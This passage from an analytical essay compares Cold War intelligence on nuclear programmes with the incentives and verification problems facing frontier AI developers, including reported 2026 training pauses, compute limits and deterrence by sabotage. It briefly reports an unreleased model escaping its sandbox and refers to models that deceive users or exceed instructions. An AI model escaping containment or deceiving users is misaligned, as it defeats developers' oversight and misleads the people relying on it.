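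Miller concludes that the analysts learned from their mistakes. Spy satellites cannot explain the improvement. The United States introduced its Corona satellites in 1959, just before accuracy rose, but among nuclear programmes they concentrated on China, India, Israel, Taiwan and North Korea, not on the allies about which forecasts improved. Analysts had assessed only two of those five countries both before and after 1958, and accuracy rose for China and fell for Israel. President Kennedy's greater interest in non-proliferation cannot explain the improvement either, because accuracy had already risen before he took office.

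Accuracy varied a good deal between countries with a record of interest in the bomb.

| Country | Testable forecasts, 1957–66 | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| West Germany | 20 | 80% |
| Sweden | 13 | 85% |
| Australia | 5 | 60% |
| Switzerland | 5 | 100% |
| South Africa | 3 | 33% |
| Argentina, Brazil, Taiwan | 2 each | 100% |
| South Korea | 1 | 0% |

Most of these samples are too small to rank countries. South Africa's score, for example, comes from three forecasts, one of them correct. The overall rate also somewhat overstates the analysts' accuracy, because Miller had to leave out 54 assessments with words such as "might" or "possibly", which analysts probably used most when they were unsure. From 1960 to 1966 analysts were right in 84 per cent of their predictions of proliferation and 88 per cent of their predictions of restraint, so they did not succeed just by predicting that nothing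 would happen. A forecast from 1974 scored 89 per cent, so the improvement lasted beyond the study's main period.

Alex Bollfrass, writing for Good Authority, compared how American, British, and East and West German intelligence tracked foreign nuclear programmes during the Cold War. By his calculation, British and American estimates were correct well over 90 per cent of the time, while those of continental European agencies were wrong half the time. Since the 1960s, underestimates have been ten times as common as overestimates.

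*Misunderestimation* (2006), an unpublished conference paper on sixteen states that apparently sought the bomb, concluded the opposite, that Washington had overestimated programmes far more often than it underestimated them or got them right. The period studied may explain part of the disagreement, since Miller's results confirm that overestimates were common in the late 1950s. The definition of an error probably matters too, because an analyst can overrate a government's wish for a bomb while underrating its progress towards one.

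If Bollfrass is right, governments with secret programmes had a fair chance of getting further than Washington realised. Taiwan and South Africa both did in the 1980s. Any government that held back for fear of American intelligence therefore overestimated how well the Americans could track its technical progress.

### Seeing a plant and reading a mind

Analysts can photograph a plant, trace its equipment or measure its uranium, but this evidence does not establish whether the government will use the plant for a bomb, and sometimes the government has not decided.

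CIA analysts faced this problem in South Africa. Aerial photographs of the enrichment plant at Valindaba showed positions for about 329 groups of equipment. The analysts calculated that the plant was too small to fuel even one of the country's planned power reactors, but much larger than necessary to prove that the process worked. They inferred that South Africa had wanted the option of making bomb-grade uranium. Yet in *South Africa's Nuclear Options and Decisionmaking Structures*, written in 1978, they cautioned that the plant's existence did not prove that South Africa planned to use that option. Eight months after the Kalahari discovery, they were "still far from certain" what the South Africans were doing.

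Intelligence analysts missed Argentina's enrichment plant, but their finding that the country had no military programme has held up. In India, analysts could see the facilities, but satellites were little help in predicting whether the government would build weapons because it had not yet decided. A 1966 American estimate predicted that India would have a bomb within a few years and treated an Israeli bomb as only a possibility.

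Forecasts in the late 1950s gave too much weight to reactors. Analysts did better once they followed politics, which in Sweden meant reading the public debate and embassy reports. Even then, they understood the Swedish government's behaviour better than its reasons. One memorandum argued that the government's excuse for delay was losing plausibility because Sweden would have home-produced plutonium by the early 1970s. The analysts apparently did not know that Erlander had made up his mind.

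Miller compared analysts' estimates for West Germany and Japan with later histories and found that the analysts had mostly been right for the right reasons. They recognised in 1960 that Germans doubted American protection but would prefer a shared nuclear force to one of their own. But they overrated the importance of Germany's treaty promises and of Japanese public opposition, and took several years to see how much American objections mattered in both countries.

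Formal commitments can also reveal intentions. Bollfrass found that analysts learned a lot from the restrictions a government refused to accept, and did not simply believe promises to forgo the bomb. The South Korean defence ministry's opposition to the NPT was one such clue. But Park later ratified the treaty and continued the weapons programme, so a signature was much weaker evidence than a refusal.

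### Who did the watching

Most of the important information came from a few well-placed people: diplomats and foreign suppliers in South Korea, and embassy staff, inspectors and one senior engineer in Taiwan. Satellites exposed the South African test site, journalists exposed the Brazilian one, and Swedish and Argentine officials announced the rest themselves.

None of these discoveries is known to have required surveillance of a population, but the files are incomplete. The CIA has refused to release the South Korean study of January 1975, and much of the intelligence on Taiwan remains secret. American agencies also intercepted foreign communications, which may have contributed in ways the released papers do not show. Even so, the targets would have been a few ministries, laboratories and companies, because a bomb requires rare materials and large plants.

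Suppliers are less reliable sources than these two Asian cases suggest. Bollfrass found that intelligence was usually less accurate about programmes that imported heavily, including Pakistan's. Inspections made intelligence more accurate, because they make secret work harder to hide even when inspectors only check the accounts of declared plants.

### Would they have stopped unwatched?

Four of the seven countries would probably have ended up without nuclear weapons even if nobody had been watching. Argentina never ordered a bomb while its plant was secret. Sweden and Switzerland refused to fund weapons for reasons that had little to do with detection. But American conditions on reactor fuel made Sweden's choice easier, and the Swiss might have kept their option open longer without some assurance about Germany.

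Of the four cases, South Africa is the least certain to have depended on detection. De Klerk faced no discovery that forced him to act, and peace in Angola had removed much of the reason for having the weapons. But foreign suspicion was one reason South Africa's nuclear trade was restricted, and he wanted those restrictions lifted. Without that suspicion, he would have gained less by disarming, though he might still have done so.

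Without detection, South Korea and Taiwan would very probably have continued their weapons programs. They might have stopped short of assembling weapons, as the 1972 estimate predicted for Taiwan, but they would have had plutonium and the means to produce more. Brazil's outcome is less certain. Its armed forces were preparing a test site, which its elected presidents might have closed even without the newspaper reports, though probably later.

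This count leaves out governments that never started because they expected others to catch them. In *The Role of Detection in Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime*, Peh and Park (2026) argue that the NPT and the IAEA contribute mainly by finding violations, because nobody can punish an undetected violation. They add that governments are more willing to comply when they can see that others do. Iraq, an NPT member, worked in secret, and inspectors overlooked the violation until after the 1991 war. Its government showed no sign of stopping on its own.

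## Do the same incentives exist for AI developers?

A frontier AI developer is a company or state that trains AI models at or near the leading edge of capability. The best known are American companies such as OpenAI, maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, maker of Claude. Their leaders now say that future systems could escape human control, and they have started to discuss holding back. Sweden, Switzerland and Argentina did not build nuclear weapons mainly because they did not want them enough. If AI developers had similar reasons, some of them might hold back even without outside monitoring.

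Writers on AI seldom ask this question. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and sorts them into four groups: the early years of the technology, international strategy, international institutions, and domestic safety rules. No group covers why capable states did not want the bomb. Much of the literature instead borrows the tools that governments used on states that might want it, such as inspections and control of key materials.

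According to Hatz, critics of the comparison point out that private companies lead AI development, software is hard to track, progress is very fast, and no event like Hiroshima has produced agreement about the danger. She replies that learning why a nuclear policy would fail for AI is useful in itself.

### What developers have held back from

*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had paused frontier training after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports OpenAI's statement that it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost". The two articles may or may not describe the same pause.

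In late September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Reuters (September 2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, quoted the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, as saying the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #195* (November 2026).

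On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a different kind of delay in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). The company had put off pretraining its next model for at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text. StanislavKrym (2026) quotes the passage in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. Amodei stressed that no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on improving later ones, and Amodei wants a law that sets this wait at 60 to 90 days.

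The table shows how far forecasters expect these measures to slow AI.

| Measure | Lifland | Gould and Bostock |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities arrive 2–3 days later | – |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research about 2 weeks later | Superintelligence 37 days later |
| 60-day wait (Lifland: 60–90 days) | Full automation of AI research about 2 months later | Superintelligence 126 days later |

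The first column comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, and the second from Gould and Bostock (2026), *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. Both used the AI Futures Project's model, so neither independently confirms the other. The effects are small because the developer continues its research during the wait with its best existing model, which is only slightly worse than the one being held back. Lifland thinks the figure of 2–3 days is a little too low, but the effect of a six-week delay would have to be many times larger than the model estimates to gain even two months.

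These measures resemble Sweden's "freedom of action", which postponed a decision, more than Sweden's later refusal to pay for weapons work. Amodei calls stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) compares the plan to driving through fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour. Sweden's postponement did turn into restraint, but Sweden had more than a decade for opinion to change and no rival a few months behind. By Amodei's account, American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

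### An umbrella for AI

The AI counterpart of a nuclear guarantee would be a promise of access to another country's best models, or of help against attacks that use AI. Two proposals in Hatz's review come close. Under O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace", member states would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits widely and withhold essential inputs from states that stay out. Emery-Xu and colleagues propose an "NPT+" that combines limits on the spread of advanced AI with rules on its use and a share in its benefits.

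The nuclear record suggests that a protector should be careful about what it shares. Atoms for Peace exported reactors, not just their benefits, and chips sent abroad for hospitals or universities can also train models. A protector could let allies use its models over the internet while keeping the weights at home, much as the United States keeps control of the warheads in nuclear sharing. Allies would then depend on a foreign government that could cut them off, which is what Adenauer disliked about the American arrangement.

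Even a reliable security guarantee would restrain only the states it protects. American protection gave West Germany and Japan less reason to build a bomb, but it never restrained the United States or the Soviet Union, which had no stronger power to rely on. The leading AI developers are in the same position as the superpowers. Guaranteed access to a rival's model would also do little for a company that wants to sell AI, because it would make the company a customer of that rival.

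### Restraint that costs money

Economic incentives encourage companies to develop AI, whereas they discouraged states from building nuclear weapons. A nuclear weapons programme earned nothing and put trade, loans and reactor fuel at risk. A frontier model earns revenue, so a developer that holds back gives up sales. Amodei writes that Anthropic has at times sacrificed revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission.

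In the theory section's example, a government that values the bomb at 6 and would have to spend 8 to build it refrains even if it could build in secret. Suppose an AI developer faces the same numbers but can also earn 5 from sales. Building is now worth 3 more than it costs, so the developer refrains only if it might be discovered. If discovery would make it lose 20, the chance of discovery must be above 3/20, or 0.15, for it to refrain.

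Competition adds to the problem. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement*, model research institutions deciding how far to refuse military uses of AI. Each chooses a level of restraint r between 0 and 1 to maximise

β(1 − r)r̄ + γr − κr²

Here r̄ is the average restraint of an institution's competitors, β the advantage of being less restrained than they are, γ the prestige of behaving well and κ the cost of restraint. The institution's best level of restraint is r = (γ − βr̄)/(2κ), or zero if that is negative. With the paper's illustrative values (β = 0.8, γ = 0.3, κ = 0.6), an institution whose competitors show no restraint chooses 0.25. If their average rises to 0.375, it chooses zero, because it gains most by moving ahead while others hold back. If every institution reasons this way, they all settle at 0.15.

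Nobody has measured these values for AI companies, and a different formula could give a different result. But the model shows a real difference from the Swiss case, where confidence that Germany would not build a bomb made it easier for Switzerland to refrain. AI executives say their position is closer to Switzerland's. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, talked to staff in September about coordinating a voluntary pause with rival companies. A company can sincerely prefer that everyone slow down and still profit most if only its rivals slow down, so each company needs a way to check that the others have.

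### Leaders, employees and reputations

Hymans found that few heads of government badly wanted a bomb, and most of them reached office for unrelated reasons. The heads of AI companies, by contrast, run organisations whose purpose is to build the technology. Amodei writes that he joined the field in 2014 because he expected AI to speed up medical research. He also writes that authoritarian states must not be the first to build powerful AI, and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts without argument that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

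Roger Dearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, explains why a worried leader might keep developing AI. If a leader thinks AI has an 80 per cent chance of going well if their own company moves quickly, but only 60 per cent if a rival does, then in their view stopping alone would double the risk of disaster, from 20 to 40 per cent. This reasoning holds if the leader is right about the rivals and cannot persuade them to slow down. But every leader who thinks their own company is the most careful can reach the same conclusion, and at most one of them can be right about their company.

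In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways to slow automated AI development. They said every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. Unlike the Göttingen physicists, they did not promise to refuse any work.

Staff have more influence when a company gives them authority. *The AI Pause That Should Change the Question* (2026), a Moveable Feed newsletter, reports that OpenAI stopped a planned release after internal researchers raised safety concerns. These researchers were in a position closer to Vikram Sarabhai's in India than to the Göttingen physicists', because they worked inside the organisation that had to decide. Sahoo and colleagues want to formalise such power by giving institutions a legally protected veto over dangerous uses of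 research.

Employees can also pressure companies by leaving or by choosing where to work. Amodei describes recruits who told the companies they had turned down that they chose Anthropic for a particular safety practice, and says those companies then took more interest in the practice. But refusal to work may lose force as AI does more of the research, because companies will need fewer researchers. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) attributes the recent acceleration mainly to AI's growing ability to build its successors.

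Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers an agreement among NATO members and China in which no party can shut down another's computers. He expects parties to comply mainly because a violation would damage their reputations. This is conformity in Rublee's sense, and it restrains a developer only if others can detect its violations.

AI developers currently gain prestige by building AI. Hatz cites Barnhart, who has written about the American–Soviet space race and sees a similar incentive in the rivalry between the United States and China. A norm against some kinds of AI could still form. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote in November that they would rather never build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, than give up human control of the future. They said every frontier lab should be willing to make the same commitment.

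### What would count as a violation?

The nuclear norm became easier to enforce because people could agree on what violated it. A country either had an explosive device or did not, and inspectors could measure the material for one in kilograms. Even so, until 1991 Argentina and Brazil used the idea of a "peaceful nuclear explosion" to make it less clear what counted as a violation.

AI capabilities increase by degrees, and the same model can write software for a hospital and for an attacker. The most common proposal is to limit computing power rather than capabilities. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) cites earlier proposals for limits of 10²⁵ arithmetic operations for a training run and 10²⁰ operations per second for a cluster of chips. A cluster at the second limit, working at full speed, would reach the first in about 28 hours, so inspectors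 would have to watch it continuously.

Better algorithms would also make any fixed limit outdated. If, for example, they halved the computing power needed for a given ability every year, then after three years a run at the legal limit would produce a model that would have needed eight times as much computing power when the limit was set. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that expert panels should lower the limit regularly. Finke also expects that a limit below current practice would slow progress but not stop it.

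OpenAI has suggested measuring the models instead. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that Jakub Pachocki proposed perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, as a shared measure. Altman and Brockman adopted it a week later and proposed that developers show they have adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. According to Constantin, their post did not set the first limit, name anyone to check compliance or specify a penalty. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* presents the limits as a way to preserve human control while continuing to build smarter AI.

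### Why the number of actors matters

Restraint is harder to rely on when more actors have to show it. If each of n actors independently refrains with probability 0.98, the chance that all refrain is 0.98ⁿ.

| Number of actors | Chance that all refrain | What each one's probability must be for a 90% chance that all do |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.979 |
| 30 | 0.55 | 0.9965 |
| 100 | 0.13 | 0.9989 |
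| 1,000 | About 2 in a billion | 0.9999 |

Suppose there are 30 actors, roughly the number of states that have had the capacity to build a bomb, and each independently has a 98 per cent chance of refraining. The chance that all of them refrain is then about 55 per cent. With 1,000 actors, about 20 would be expected to go ahead. Nuclear restraint was less common than this assumes, since ten of the 31 capable states built a weapon and only about 68 per cent refrained.

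The assumption that actors decide independently also matters. If they all made the same choice for the same reason, the chance that they all refrained would be 0.98 however many there were. Nuclear decisions were partly linked in this way, and AI developers watch each other closely. But links can also spread failure, because one company's decision to go ahead gives its rivals a reason to follow.

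How much a single failure matters also depends on the technology. The world has lived with nine nuclear-armed states. If the world could tolerate one failure among the 30 actors, the chance of an acceptable outcome would rise from 0.55 to 0.88. If one uncontrolled superintelligence could cause a worldwide catastrophe, the chance would stay at 0.55. The number of actors will probably grow as better algorithms reduce the computing power needed to reach a given ability.

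### States

The strongest argument that states could refrain from building superintelligence even if no one monitored them is that it might harm the state that built it. A government that expected to lose control of the system would not want to build it, even in secret. Finke compares this fear to the fear of nuclear war in the 1960s, which helped persuade governments to accept inspections. President Kennedy reportedly put the chance of the Cuban missile crisis leading to war at one in three or more. States that can rely on an ally's models have a further reason not to build their own.

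*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that a government that fears falling behind may accept a 10% or greater chance of losing control of AI. By contrast, before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable risk of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million. The paper also argues that armed forces want the abilities a moratorium would ban, and that a treaty without verification would be "toothless".

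Their alternative is "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which states deter each other from seeking dominance by threatening to sabotage the attempt. States would start with espionage, then move to covert sabotage, open cyberattacks and possibly strikes on data centres. This deterrence works only if states can detect each other's attempts at dominance. Spying may be easier than it was against nuclear programmes. Hendrycks and colleagues think that one unknown flaw in an office messaging system or a phone would expose most companies' projects. But a spy who can read a company's messages may still find it hard to tell a dangerous training run from an ordinary one.

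Agreements would also depend on information about outsiders. Finke suggests that a member should be able to withdraw on four months' notice, because the fastest frontier data centre so far took about that long to build. Members would need to learn of a rival's data centre almost as soon as construction began. Lifland would have the United States pause AI research to show China that it is serious, try to negotiate a joint slowdown, and resume slowly if China refused. Under a joint slowdown, each side would have to check on the other.

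It is reasonable to expect middle-sized states with a dependable ally to hold back on AI without being monitored. The case for expecting this of the United States and China is weak, because each fears the other's success more than most nuclear-capable states feared a neighbour's bomb.

### Companies

Companies already hold back some products for reasons that do not depend on inspectors. A model that deceives its users or exceeds its instructions is a bad product as well as a dangerous one, so OpenAI had commercial grounds to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic delayed training without an incident of its own to respond to. These are the best examples of an AI counterpart to demand-side restraint, and companies will still want to sell models that work if public attention moves elsewhere.

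A developer's commercial reason to make a model safer ends once the model is good enough to sell, which is a much lower bar than being safe for the world. *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) describes a company that wants outside help to do what it is reluctant to do alone. Outsiders also find it hard to tell a costly delay from an ordinary gap in the schedule. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one set of models and moved its computers to the next stage. Another replied that an employee would expose a fake pause, but Taiwan's case suggests that this can take years.

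The first step in Amodei's own plan is to give independent evaluators access like an employee's, which he calls the key step for verifying any commitment to slow down. If he is right, even the companies most willing to restrain themselves do not expect rivals to trust their commitments without verification. These companies may hold back for weeks without being monitored, but they have given little reason to expect that they would do so for years.

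### Small actors

Most people and small firms have no reason to build a frontier model, because they can buy access to one cheaply and training their own would cost far more than they could recover. They closely resemble the states that never wanted a bomb, except that many small actors also lack the means to build a model, so their inaction is not restraint in the sense used for states.

The argument against relying on restraint is that even rare exceptions add up when many people have access. If a million people could misuse a capable model and all but one in 100,000 refrained, ten would still go ahead. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore propose limiting what rogue actors can do instead of trying to influence what they want. They recommend tracking advanced chips, protecting model weights from theft and building safeguards into models, an approach based on efforts to keep fissile material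 away from terrorists.

Model weights are harder to contain than uranium because anyone who obtains a copy can make more. Hatz reports that Sastry and colleagues see no direct nuclear parallel to releasing weights and think it could undermine controls on chips. South Africa could dismantle its six bombs and put the uranium under inspection, but a developer that regretted releasing a dangerous model could delete only its own copies.
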